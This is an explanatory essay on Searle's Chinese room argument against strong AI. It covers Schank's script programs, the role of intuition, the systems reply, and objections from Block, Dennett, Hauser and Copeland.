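# Can strong AI be refuted by appeal to intuition?

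## What does strong AI claim, and what happens in the Chinese room?

Strong AI is the claim that running the right program is enough to make a computer understand, literally and in the same sense that people do. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) named the claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* and tried to refute it with a story about a man in a closed room who follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. Few arguments in the study of the mind have drawn as many replies as the Chinese room, as the story became known. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle's argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

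Many people reject the Chinese room argument because they think it rests on an intuition, a strong inclination to judge that the man (or the room, or the computer) does not understand. They see no reason why a theory of the mind should have to agree with our inclinations. Whether they are right depends on what this kind of argument can prove. We can examine that question at length without deciding whether any machine understands anything, but we need to state strong AI's claim and the Chinese room story exactly.

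### Strong and weak AI

Weak AI, as Searle called it, is the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist can write a hypothesis about memory as a program, which forces her to state it precisely and lets her test it. She need not suppose that the computer remembers anything. Searle had no objection to weak AI. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and has cognitive states of its own. Searle also took strong AI to include the claim that if the programmed computer understands, its program explains how people understand.

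People now often use "strong AI" to mean very capable AI. Searle used it for a different claim, which could be false even if a machine outdid people at every task.

Strong AI claims that computers can literally understand stories, and the word "literally" is important. People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and Searle didn't object, since this doesn't show that the door understands anything. We talk this way because we extend our own purposes to our tools. He thought that if computers understood stories only as the door understands its instructions, the question would not be worth discussing. But he took his opponents to mean more than that, and cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, who wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. Searle also granted that understanding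 comes in degrees and that some cases are unclear. For example, he understood French better than German. But he understood no Chinese, and he held that the computer's understanding is also nil, not just patchy or shallow.

### Schank's story programs

Searle used as his example the programs of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who in the 1970s were trying to get computers to answer questions about short stories. This is difficult because stories leave most things out. A reader who learns that John ordered lobster and left a large tip assumes that he ate the lobster, though this isn't stated.

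Schank's remedy was the script. As Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, defined it, a script is a predetermined chain of events that describes the normal course of a familiar situation. His restaurant script, which takes the customer's point of view, has parts for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and it runs through four scenes:

- **Entering:** go in, find a table, go to it, sit down.
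- **Ordering:** receive the menu, look at it, decide, tell the waitress.
- **Eating:** receive the food, eat it.
- **Exiting:** ask for the check, tip the waitress, go to the cashier, pay, go out.

Each step has a code for a basic type of action (INGEST for eating, ATRANS for a change of possession, PTRANS for a change of location), and each creates the conditions for the next. Given a story about a restaurant, the program matches the sentences against the script and fills in the steps the storyteller skipped.

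The Yale program that did this was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. In *What Makes SAM Run?*, Lehnert reports a session using the story about John and the lobster, which doesn't mention eating. SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate, "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed it, and "So he could leave" when asked why he paid the bill. Lehnert explains that the script includes a fixed table of goals, with eating at the top and, below it, going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving. SAM answers this type of why-question by matching and lookup alone. It finds the act in the table and returns the next goal on the level above or, if there is none, the next one on the same level.

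Searle illustrates this with two stories about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. In the first, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the hamburger pleases him, and he gives the waitress a large tip before paying his bill. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, anyone would say no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither mentions eating. A program with a restaurant script can give the same answers by matching each story to the script. On the script's normal path, tipping and paying belong to the exiting scene, which comes after the eating scene, so the program fills in the eating. For the angry customer, it needs an alternative path. In Lehnert's description, the script contains such paths for when something interferes with a goal, and the interference then explains what the customer does next.

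SAM could handle a story very like Searle's. The course slides *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce a session on a story in which John asks for a hot dog, learns that there are none, orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and leaves. SAM answered that John did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and that he did not pay because he was angry and left. The story did not mention anger or the bill.

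These programs were also brittle. According to the same slides, another script-based program, FRUMP, was given the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere" and reported an earthquake. Searle's argument did not rely on such failures, and in his own story he makes the program as good as anyone could wish. He said the argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied equally to ELIZA, an early conversation program, and to any other computer simulation of mental phenomena.

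It is less clear that Schank's group held the view under attack. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, did write that SAM was "capable of using scripts to understand". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank later explained that by "understand" he meant that SAM can build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. SAM plainly understood in that technical sense. By 2015 Schank was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it. Searle also added a note that he was not attributing the strong claims to Schank. He is arguing against anyone who concludes that a program like SAM, or a much better one, understands the story as a reader does.

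### The room

Searle proposes testing any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked on the principles that, according to the theory, all minds work on. So he puts himself in the computer's place.

He is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. Someone gives him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. He understands the rules as well as any native speaker of English would. The rules identify the characters entirely by their shapes. In the phrase *formal symbol manipulation*, "formal" means only that the symbols are handled by shape, without using what they mean. Finally, he gets a third batch of characters and more rules in English, which tell him which characters to hand back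 in response to certain shapes in that batch.

The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the characters the man hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program". The man, referred to here as the operator, does not know these names. He is doing by hand what SAM did with stories about restaurants.

Searle then compares this with answering questions in English. The people outside also give him English stories and questions, and he answers those too. Suppose the programmers become so good at writing the rules, and he so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Anyone reading his answers would find the Chinese ones as good as the English ones. But he answers the English questions because he knows what the stories are about, whereas he answers the Chinese questions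 by following the rules, without knowing that there is a hamburger in the story or even that it is a story.

The English stories matter because they let Searle compare two cases in the same man, who understands English but not Chinese. Since his answers are equally good in both languages, the quality of the answers cannot be what makes the difference between understanding and not understanding.

The basic idea of a person doing a computer's work is plausible. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out. His example played chess, and the person carrying it out did not need to know the game, or even that it was a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the ancestors of the Chinese room, along with Leibniz's picture of walking inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding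 only parts that push one another.

Searle drew two conclusions, and he was more confident of the first, that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. It seemed to him "quite obvious" that in the room he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. He argued that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room. His second conclusion concerned the claim that programs explain human understanding. He conceded that what he does with English might be just more symbol manipulation of the same sort. He found this incredible and thought that nobody had given any reason to believe it, but he said outright that he had not demonstrated it to be false.

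### Why people took the claim seriously

Part of the reason was the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question whether machines can think, but set it aside. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, we would have to find it by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the simpler version that became famous, a computer that can pass for a human being in typed conversation should count as intelligent. Typing hides voice and appearance, so the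 judge has only the conversation to go on. This is much of the test's appeal, because conversation is also most of what we go on when we credit one another with understanding. In Searle's story, the operator's answers pass the test, so if there is still no understanding, passing is not enough to establish it.

The test concerns only behaviour, but strong AI has a deeper source in functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever plays that role. Doorstops are the usual comparison, since a wedge of wood or a brick can be one if it holds a door open. Pain, on this view, is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. Neurons play that role in people, but something else might play it in an extraterrestrial, and it would seem arbitrary to deny that the creature was in pain because its chemistry was different.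 Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed a computational form of functionalism, in which the relevant roles are roles in processing information. A program specifies such processing but leaves open what carries it out. It is a short step from there to strong AI's claim that anything running the right program has a mind.

But "anything that can run it" includes a man with a rule book. It might even include the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons, a case that the philosopher Ned Block put to the functionalists two years before Searle's article. Searle uses the functionalists' own view against them, since someone who holds that it does not matter what runs the program cannot easily object to Searle running it himself.

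### The narrow argument

Without the story the argument is very short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the narrow argument, to set it apart from the larger conclusions that Searle went on to draw, and it goes roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for conversing in Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to every system that runs it, simply because the system runs it.
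2. I could run that program and not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The "I" is Searle, or any reader who knows no Chinese, and a "system" is anything that can run a program, including a person. The argument is valid. Under premise 1, strong AI has to hold for every system that runs the program, so a single exception would refute it, and premise 2 provides one. The words "by doing so" are needed because a native speaker of Chinese could sit in the room, follow the rules and understand every question, but none of her understanding would come from running the program.

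Premise 1 nearly restates strong AI, but it leaves open what the system in the room is supposed to be. Schank was inconsistent about what does the understanding. He credits the computer in the title of one of his papers, but the program in the text. In the room, the candidates include the operator and the whole made up of operator, rules and paper. According to a well-known reply, the systems reply, the whole understands Chinese although the operator does not.

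Premise 2 has two parts. The first is that a person could run the program, which some critics dispute. Mark Sprevak, for example, has objected to the assumption that any system can run any program. The second is that this person would still understand no Chinese, and only the story supports this part. Searle later gave a different argument, from general premises about syntax (the form of symbols) and semantics (their meaning), which at first sight depends less on the story.

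Searle's conclusion is much narrower than people often take it to be. He denied only that something could think *solely* in virtue of running the right program. He thought that machines can obviously think, since we are such machines ourselves. He also thought that a man-made machine could think if its makers duplicated whatever in the brain produces thought, and he left it as an empirical question whether some quite different chemistry might do as well. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the unexciting sense that brains can think and a brain, like almost anything else, fits the description of some program.

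So the narrow argument is compatible with engineers building artificial minds, and even with every such mind running software, provided that something besides the software helps make it a mind. Some of Searle's critics said that AI would one day include devices with whatever causal powers the brain turns out to need. Searle replied that he did not object to that, but that it changed the subject, because he was attacking the thesis that mental processes just are computations over formal symbols.

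### A judgement about an imagined case

Searle's support for the second half of premise 2 is that it seems obvious to him. Philosophers would call this an appeal to intuition. An intuition here is a judgement, or an inclination to judge, that one has not reached by conscious reasoning from stated premises. The Chinese room is a thought experiment, in which Searle describes a situation that nobody has set up and asks what would be true in it. If he succeeds, he has refuted strong AI a priori, that is, without observation or experiment.

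To beg the question is to use as a premise something that only a person who already accepts the conclusion has reason to accept. Searle said that the systems reply does this, and critics have said that he does too.

If readers agree with Searle that the operator does not understand Chinese, how much that counts against strong AI depends on what kind of claim strong AI is. If it were a claim about the meaning of the English phrase "understands Chinese", their judgement should count for a great deal, because competent speakers are the authorities on how they use their words, and here they decline to apply the phrase. Common judgement does not have the same authority over theories about the nature of things. For most of history, nearly everyone found it obvious that the earth stands still. Strong AI resembles both kinds of claim. Its defenders mean it as a theory of what understanding is, one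 that might surprise us, yet they also say that computers understand in the ordinary, literal sense of the word, which is the sense in which Searle says he does not understand Chinese. The problem is whether a judgement like his, about a case that exists only in description, can refute such a theory.

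## At which steps does the argument rely on intuition?

The narrow argument needs one judgement about an imagined case, that a person could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. Searle's article contains several more, which he needs when he turns from the operator to computers and to his critics. Four of them carry most of the weight in Searle's text:

1. The operator does not understand Chinese.
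2. A computer running the program has nothing that the operator lacks.
3. The operator, the rules and the paper, taken together, do not understand Chinese.
4. A system of water pipes that copies the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain does not understand Chinese.

Critics can object to the use of intuition in either of two judgements. One is a man's report that he himself doesn't understand Chinese. The other is someone's judgement, from outside, that a roomful of paper or a set of pipes doesn't understand Chinese, even though it is unlike anything he has met. A good defence of the self-report may not support the judgement about the paper or pipes.

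### From the operator to the computer

Searle calls it "quite obvious" that the operator does not understand Chinese. This judgement is a prediction about what Searle would find if he sat in the room, which nobody has done. It rests only on his knowledge that he can't read Chinese now and his assumption that handling characters by their shapes would not teach him.

Searle's judgement about the computer takes the argument from the man to the machine. He argues that a real computer "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing". Read literally, this is false, because a computer has circuits and enormous speed and the man has neither. Searle was more careful in a 1999 summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he says that no computer, "qua computer", has anything the man does not have. This means that when it comes to running the program, the man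 and the computer are equal. On that reading the step needs no intuition. Strong AI holds that the program is enough for understanding, whatever runs it, so its defenders cannot say that the circuits supply what the man lacks.

Searle also wanted to conclude that Schank's computer understands nothing at all, which requires assuming that nothing else about the machine produces understanding. The philosopher Larry Hauser (1997) showed in *Searle's Chinese Box* that this is a large assumption. Even if brains produce thought through their chemistry and their electrical switching is irrelevant, it would not follow that electrical switching is irrelevant in a computer. Similarly, a petrol engine's power depends on its displacement and compression ratio. An electric motor has neither, but it produces horsepower through electromagnetic properties that contribute nothing to the petrol engine's power.

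The claim that existing computers understand nothing rests partly on an impression of what computers are like. Searle expresses this impression when he says that his car and his adding machine are "not in that line of business". The narrow argument does not need this impression, because it concerns only what the program contributes.

### Bits of paper and water pipes

Searle answered the systems reply by having the operator memorise the whole program, so that the entire system is inside him. But he said he felt embarrassed to give even this answer, because the reply seemed to him so implausible to start with. According to the reply, although a person doesn't understand Chinese, "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might. Searle found it hard to imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could find this at all plausible.

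In these remarks, Searle says how the idea strikes him but gives no reason to think it false. He also can't appeal to his own experience, as he could when the question was whether the operator alone understands Chinese, because if the operator and the paper together did understand it, the operator would not notice.

Searle also relies on similar intuitive judgments about other cases. If having the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, he argues, then his stomach might understand something too, since at some level of description it processes information. He assumes that nobody wants to say this. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies, openly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that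 denies this is false. He thus treats a judgment about thermostats as a constraint on every theory of the mind.

The water pipes come from Searle's answer to the brain simulator reply, which he had heard at Berkeley and MIT. In this reply, a program does not use information about restaurants, as Schank's did, but simulates the actual sequence of nerve-cell firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is following a story and answering questions about it. The machine might even run many programs in parallel, as the brain presumably does. Those who gave this reply thought that such a machine must understand the story, because if we denied that it did, we would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker did. They saw no difference between the two at the level of the synapses, where one nerve cell acts on another.

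Searle first remarked that this was an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the attraction of strong AI had been that one could learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man in the room operates a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters come in, the man consults a program, written in English, to see which valves to open and which to close. After he has turned the right ones, the Chinese answer comes out of the pipes.

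Searle says that the man certainly doesn't understand Chinese, and neither do the pipes. He calls it absurd to think that the man and the pipes together do, and adds that the man could in principle carry out all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. He thinks the simulation copies the wrong thing about the brain, because it reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

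The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the basis of the judgement has changed by this point. In the first version of the story, Searle could say that he himself would not understand Chinese. In the version with water pipes, he only keeps the water moving, and we rely on the intuition behind Leibniz's mill, that waterworks don't understand anything. His ignorance of Chinese hardly matters any more, because most people would reach the same verdict if a motor turned the valves instead.

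Searle's list of the parts that don't understand also fails to settle whether the whole system does. Donald Walter, a brain researcher and one of the first to comment on the article, gave the example of a thermostat. Neither the metal strip nor the furnace can keep a room's temperature within limits alone, but together they can. Understanding may be nothing like temperature control, but without the argument about parts, Searle's remaining support is the feeling that it would be absurd for such a system to understand.

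Many thought experiments work this way. Hauser's *Chinese Room Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the pipes with a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1976, made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Block's population of China is another example. Each thought experiment describes a ridiculous contraption that could run the program, as functionalists generally concede, and relies on the reader to feel that no such contraption could have a mind. If the reader does feel this and is right, running the program is not enough for a mind.

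Searle does not always side with such feelings. Some critics asked him to imagine a robot that behaves just as a person does, with a computer in its head simulating a whole human brain. He agreed that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought that once we learned a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would drop the idea and regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle therefore expects further knowledge to defeat a strong inclination to see a mind, and his critics can argue that it would also defeat the inclination to see no mind in the pipes.

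### The charge of 1980

The journal printed the article with 27 commentaries, and several commentators objected to its reliance on intuition. Ned Block put the objection most directly, writing that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He argued that other considerations can override intuitions, and sometimes should. He also suggested that we might have to revise our concept of understanding. If certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings, and so shared whatever underlying nature makes us thinkers, then we should apply the word "understand" to them, however odd this sounded at first.

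Block thought there was empirical evidence that thinking is a kind of formal symbol manipulation. If there is, untutored intuition is weak evidence against the theory, just as the fact that the earth looks flat from where we stand does not refute the evidence that it is round.

Block's population of China thought experiment was itself an appeal to intuition against functionalism, so he was not a partisan of strong AI. But he had already written in 1978, in a passage that *The China Brain* reproduces, that such appeals are especially suspect when we are judging whether something has a mind, because no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of experience, "least of all a brain".

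Other commentators made similar charges. Daniel Dennett, who called the story an "intuition pump", argued that one could produce contrary intuitions just as easily. John Marshall compared the conviction that thermostats have no beliefs to the conviction that tables are solid, which physics has overturned. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought Searle was appealing to intuitions about the meaning of the word "understanding", and said that his own were different and had nothing to do with biology. He suspected that most people's were like his, because a good enough simulation could fool people into thinking that a computer understood, whereas nobody would believe that a simulation of photosynthesis had made sugar.

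Dennett made the point again fifteen years later, in a letter to The New York Review of Books answering a November 1995 article by Searle. He wrote that Searle starts from "bedrock, time-tested intuitions" about consciousness and dismisses any theory that challenges them. Dennett expected the problem of consciousness to stay unsolved until someone found a "dead obvious intuition" and showed it to be false.

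### Searle's answer

Searle replied to the commentators in the same issue and rejected the charge outright. He wrote that when he says he does not understand Chinese, he is reporting "a plain fact about me" and not just an inclination. If someone gives him rules for manipulating Chinese symbols that leave him no way to attach any meaning to the symbols, he argued, he still doesn't understand Chinese, and this is "the very same fact as before". He described his article as an attempt to work out the logical consequences of such facts. He allowed that intuition figures in any argument in some sense, but he thought that anyone who saw the dispute as a contest between his intuitions and other people's had misunderstood it.

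This is a good defence of the judgement about the operator. Someone who says he can't read Chinese is not offering a theory, and we don't normally tell him that it is only his intuition. But the plain fact is about Searle as he is now, outside the room. He also needs the claim that following the rules would leave him as he is, and he gets that from the way he has described the rules.

Searle explained this in answer to Dennett, who had asked whether he wouldn't understand Chinese if the robot controlled by the program were his own body. Searle said that it depended on details Dennett had left out. If one of the instructions were to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon guess that the sign meant "pass the salt" and start to learn Chinese. But one could equally describe the case so that he had no way of guessing, and then he would learn nothing.

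Stipulating that the operator doesn't understand Chinese seems fair if it means only that the operator gets no clues. The argument can't fairly stipulate that running the program produces no understanding, because proponents of strong AI hold that it does. Still, few critics have disputed this step. Those who give the systems reply begin by granting that the operator doesn't understand Chinese.

The plain fact does not support the judgement that a computer has nothing the operator lacks. But that judgement needs little support, because the version the narrow argument requires follows from the thesis of strong AI itself.

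The answer fails for the man with his paper and for the pipes. Facts about what Searle understands don't settle what a larger system understands when he is only part of it, unless we add a principle connecting the two. Block's complaint about "certain entities" fits these systems best. When Searle replies that it is a plain fact about him that he doesn't understand Chinese, he is defending a judgement that most of his opponents already accept.

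He did separately defend one outsider's verdict, the one about thermostats. He told Marshall that we discovered facts about the microstructure of tables that nobody had known, whereas the relevant facts about thermostats are all quite well known already. To show that a thermostat had beliefs in the sense that he does, we would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle it had a nervous system capable of supporting mental states. He could argue similarly that we know what the paper in the room is and what the rules tell the man to do, so we should not expect to discover a hidden fact that proves us wrong.

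This is Searle's best reply to the comparison with the flat earth, and it is persuasive for thermostats but less so for the room. We may know every physical fact about a mechanism without knowing which of those facts matter for understanding. Strong AI is a theory about which ones matter, and it picks out the organisation described by the program. Searle assumes a different theory when he asks for a nervous system. A thermostat is also simple enough to understand by looking at it, whereas no one in 1980 had seen a program that could answer questions like a native speaker, and no one could have told by inspecting such a program whether it understood.

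At one point Searle admitted that his intuitions clashed with Dennett's. Dennett had said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." They disagreed about whether understanding belongs to a whole person or to a part of one. The systems reply similarly raises the question of whether the whole room could understand even though the man inside it doesn't.

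### Could the operator be wrong about himself?

Hauser is among the few who dispute even the judgement about the operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his *Nixin' goes to china* (2002) compares Searle with Descartes. Descartes found that he could clearly imagine existing without his body, and concluded that he could exist without it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because what we can imagine may still be impossible. On this account, Searle makes a similar leap when he infers that he understands nothing from the fact that this seems obvious to him.

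Hauser had set out the objection in more detail in 1997. He doubted that any human could run the program. An operator using paper would be far too slow to hold a conversation, and one working in his head would make so many mistakes that the program would almost certainly crash or produce garbage. Nobody knows what it would be like to perform such a superhuman feat. Hauser suspected that if he could do it, he would become aware of what the symbols meant.

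But suppose the operator does it and still doesn't feel that he understands Chinese. Hauser said the operator might understand it unconsciously. Ordinarily, when a person doesn't understand Chinese, this is apparent both to him and to anyone who questions him in Chinese. Searle designed the room so that these two kinds of evidence conflict, and then he trusts the operator's own sense that he doesn't understand over his excellent answers to every question. A functionalist has no reason to treat that sense as decisive, and in Hauser's view only someone who already identifies thought with private experience does.

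Hauser supports this with examples of people doing intellectual work without knowing it. He reports that during the Second World War, members of the women's branch of the Royal Navy deciphered German naval messages by following Turing's procedures, without knowing what the work was for. Turing took them to be really deciphering. Newell and Simon likewise treated people who carried out deductions "in the blind" as really deducing. These examples help only if understanding is like deciphering. A person can decipher a message by using a correct method to turn it into plain text, without knowing what the text means. It is much more doubtful that a person can understand a sentence without knowing what it means.

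Searle need not rest his case on how things feel to the operator, because people can also show by their behavior that they don't know a word. If someone asks the operator in English what the character for "hamburger" stands for, he can't say. If he is shown the character on a card, along with a hamburger and a shoe, he won't know which one to pick. If someone slips him a note in Chinese warning that the building is on fire, he will use his rules to produce a suitable reply and stay where he is. This evidence is public, and it agrees with what he says about himself. Descartes had no comparable evidence that he could exist without his body.

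In his reply to the commentators, Searle also admitted that he could be mistaken. He wrote that his ignorance of Chinese is an empirical fact, and that we might discover that he is a competent speaker of Mandarin, contrary to his deepest beliefs. To show this, we would at least have to establish that he unconsciously knows the meanings of many Chinese expressions.

Hauser would answer that the Chinese conversation establishes just that. This assumes that the conversation is evidence about the operator. Wilensky imagined a test. We pass in a note that asks, in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?", and a note comes back, also in Chinese, saying of course. Then we ask the operator in English whether he knows Chinese, and he says no. Wilensky concluded that we had been talking to two different systems. If so, the fluent answers are evidence about the whole system and give us no reason to overrule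 the operator's own answer. The judgement about the operator then stands, and the argument depends on what to say about the system.

### Clear cases and zero understanding

Some of the AI researchers who heard Searle's argument replied that "understanding" is too loose a word to support a refutation. They said that there are different kinds and levels of understanding, and that sometimes it is neither simply true nor simply false that a person understands something. In many cases, they argued, we have to decide whether to call something understanding, because no plain fact settles the question. Searle agreed, but said he needed only clear cases in which the word literally applies and clear cases in which it doesn't. His examples were that he understood English and did not understand Chinese.

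Searle put the computer's understanding at "zero", not merely low, for two reasons. If the operator gained even a slight grasp of Chinese from running the program, a defender of strong AI could say that a better program would give him more. And if whether he understood Chinese were just a matter of how we decide to talk, Searle's decision would refute nobody.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt later objected that we cannot settle such questions without a definition of "understand" that supplies a test. But we don't need a definition when a case is clear. We can know that a stone is not alive without being able to define life. A definition would help with viruses, because people who know all about them still disagree about whether they are alive.

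The operator is a clear case, like the stone. He can't translate a single character, and nearly everyone on both sides agrees that he understands no Chinese. Informed people have disagreed since 1980 about whether the room as a whole understands it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes intuitions about the experiment as "irremediably at loggerheads". Searle finds the room as clear a case as his adding machine, but the room can say in Chinese, as well as a native speaker, whether the man in the story ate his hamburger, and the adding machine can't.

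## Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Searle complained that the systems reply "simply begs the question", and some of his critics say the same of his argument. The philosopher Tim Crane wrote in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) that Searle's argument begs the question because it in effect denies the central thesis of AI, that thinking is formal symbol manipulation. Crane thought Searle was right to deny it. An argument that begs the question can still have a true conclusion, but it gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

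Whether Searle's argument begs the question depends on whether someone who still believes in strong AI could have reason to accept his premises. It isn't enough that the premises guarantee the conclusion, since that is true of every valid argument. In the narrow argument, Searle says that he could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. Most believers in strong AI grant this, including everyone who gives the systems reply, so the premise doesn't beg the question against them.

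But Searle soon moves from saying that he would not understand the stories to a stronger claim. He writes that "the computer and the program are functioning, and there is no understanding". This could mean that there is no understanding in him, or none anywhere in the room. Believers in strong AI have no reason to accept that there is none anywhere, because strong AI implies that there is some. Crane's charge is fair if Searle uses the stronger claim as a premise, but not if he derives it from something his opponents accept.

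### Equivocation and invalid steps

Critics often say that Searle begs the question when they mean that his argument has a different fault, such as equivocation, which is using an expression in two senses so that the premises only seem to connect. In the narrow argument, strong AI implies that every "system" that runs the program understands Chinese. If the operator is that system, his ignorance of Chinese is a counterexample and the argument is valid. If the system is the operator together with the rules and the paper, strong AI doesn't imply that the operator himself understands Chinese, so his ignorance is not a counterexample.

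Another possible fault is an invalid step from part to whole. No single player in an orchestra can perform a symphony, but it doesn't follow that the orchestra can't. The inference fails even though the premise is true and no word is used in two senses.

The same gap in Searle's argument can produce all three faults, depending on how we write the argument down. If we start from the operator and conclude something about the whole room, the step is invalid. If we let "system" cover both, we equivocate. We can make the argument valid by adding a premise that rules out understanding in the rest of the room, but it then begs the question unless we can support that premise with a reason a believer in strong AI could accept. Hauser separately objects that the argument is an *ignoratio elenchi*, a proof of something other than the point at issue. He takes that point to be whether computers can or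 do think, which Searle's narrow conclusion leaves open.

### The man who memorises the program

In the systems reply, the operator is one part of a larger system. Searle says this system also includes a large ledger containing the rules, scratch paper and pencils for calculations, and "data banks" of Chinese characters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit. Nobody expects a central processing unit to understand a story without the memory that holds the program and the data.

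In Searle's answer, the man memorises all of this and does the calculations in his head, so he no longer needs the room. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is now "just a part of him".

This improves on the original story, because we can no longer say that the understanding depends on something outside the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a later argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who regains the ability to recall things by writing them in notebooks. If moving information out of the head can preserve an ability, moving it into the head should do so too, and the man who memorises the ledger should gain whatever abilities the room had. However, Otto can read his notes and knows what they are about. The man in the room memorises instructions about shapes,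 so it is less clear that he would gain the abilities of the whole room.

Searle expected his opponents to say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that follows rules written in English for handling meaningless symbols.

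In this reply, Searle assumes what he needs to show. The man knows only which shape follows which, but Searle's opponents were talking about a subsystem that might know more than the man does. Searle describes what the subsystem knows by describing what the man knows. If the two could differ, we can't infer what the subsystem knows from that description.

Searle's countercharge is more convincing. He asked what independent grounds anyone has for saying that the man "must" have a subsystem that understands Chinese. The only grounds he could find were that the man has the right program and can pass the Turing test, and he told the story to challenge the idea that these are enough for understanding. Someone who says that the system understands *because* it runs the right program and gives the right answers is therefore assuming strong AI. The charge doesn't apply to someone who says only that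 Searle hasn't ruled out that the system understands.

### Copeland's logical reply

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, answers Searle without claiming that the system understands anything. He asks why we should consult the operator, who is only one part of the system. Asking the system itself wouldn't help, because it would say that it understands Chinese, and whether to believe it is the point in dispute. Searle therefore has to infer that the system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the operator never learns it by handling the symbols.

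Copeland objects that this inference is invalid. He compares it to arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company that employs him has never done so either. He later called his objection the logical reply. In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, Restrepo (2012) quotes him describing it as "a point about entailment". A premise entails a conclusion if the conclusion can't be false when the premise is true. One can give the logical reply and still think that the system understands nothing, as Copeland thinks of Schank's SAM. He also agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question.

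Robert Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a similar example of Copeland's, in which an employee has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation may have some. Damper says that company law creates such organisations to stand in for individuals, and that nothing like this is true of the Chinese room. But Copeland needs only to show that inferences from an employee to an organisation, or from a part to a whole, can fail, so the two cases don't have to be alike in this respect. Searle would have to show that something special about understanding makes his inference safe.

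The memorised version contains an attempt to do this. According to Copeland, it becomes valid if we add two premises:

1. The system is part of the operator.
2. If the operator can't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

Copeland calls the general form of the second premise the "Part-Of" principle, the principle that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. He thinks Searle gives no reason to believe this, and that it is false. In an example from a 2002 paper, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modules in our brains enable us to catch cricket balls by solving tensor equations (equations relating arrays of numbers), though few cricketers could solve a tensor equation if they were shown one.

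One could object that these modules don't solve equations. Their activity may merely fit the equations, just as a planet's orbit fits Newton's laws although the planet calculates nothing. Another of Copeland's examples avoids this problem. AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, leaving all his faculties intact. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with reasoning about past and future. The researchers type in formulas, and the man watches the input and output on a screen without understanding any of it. A part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

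Searle could insist that the man *can* now prove the theorems, since a part of him does. But then the man's denial that he can would be no evidence that he can't. The operator's denial that he understands Chinese would likewise be no evidence that he doesn't, and Searle's whole argument depends on that denial.

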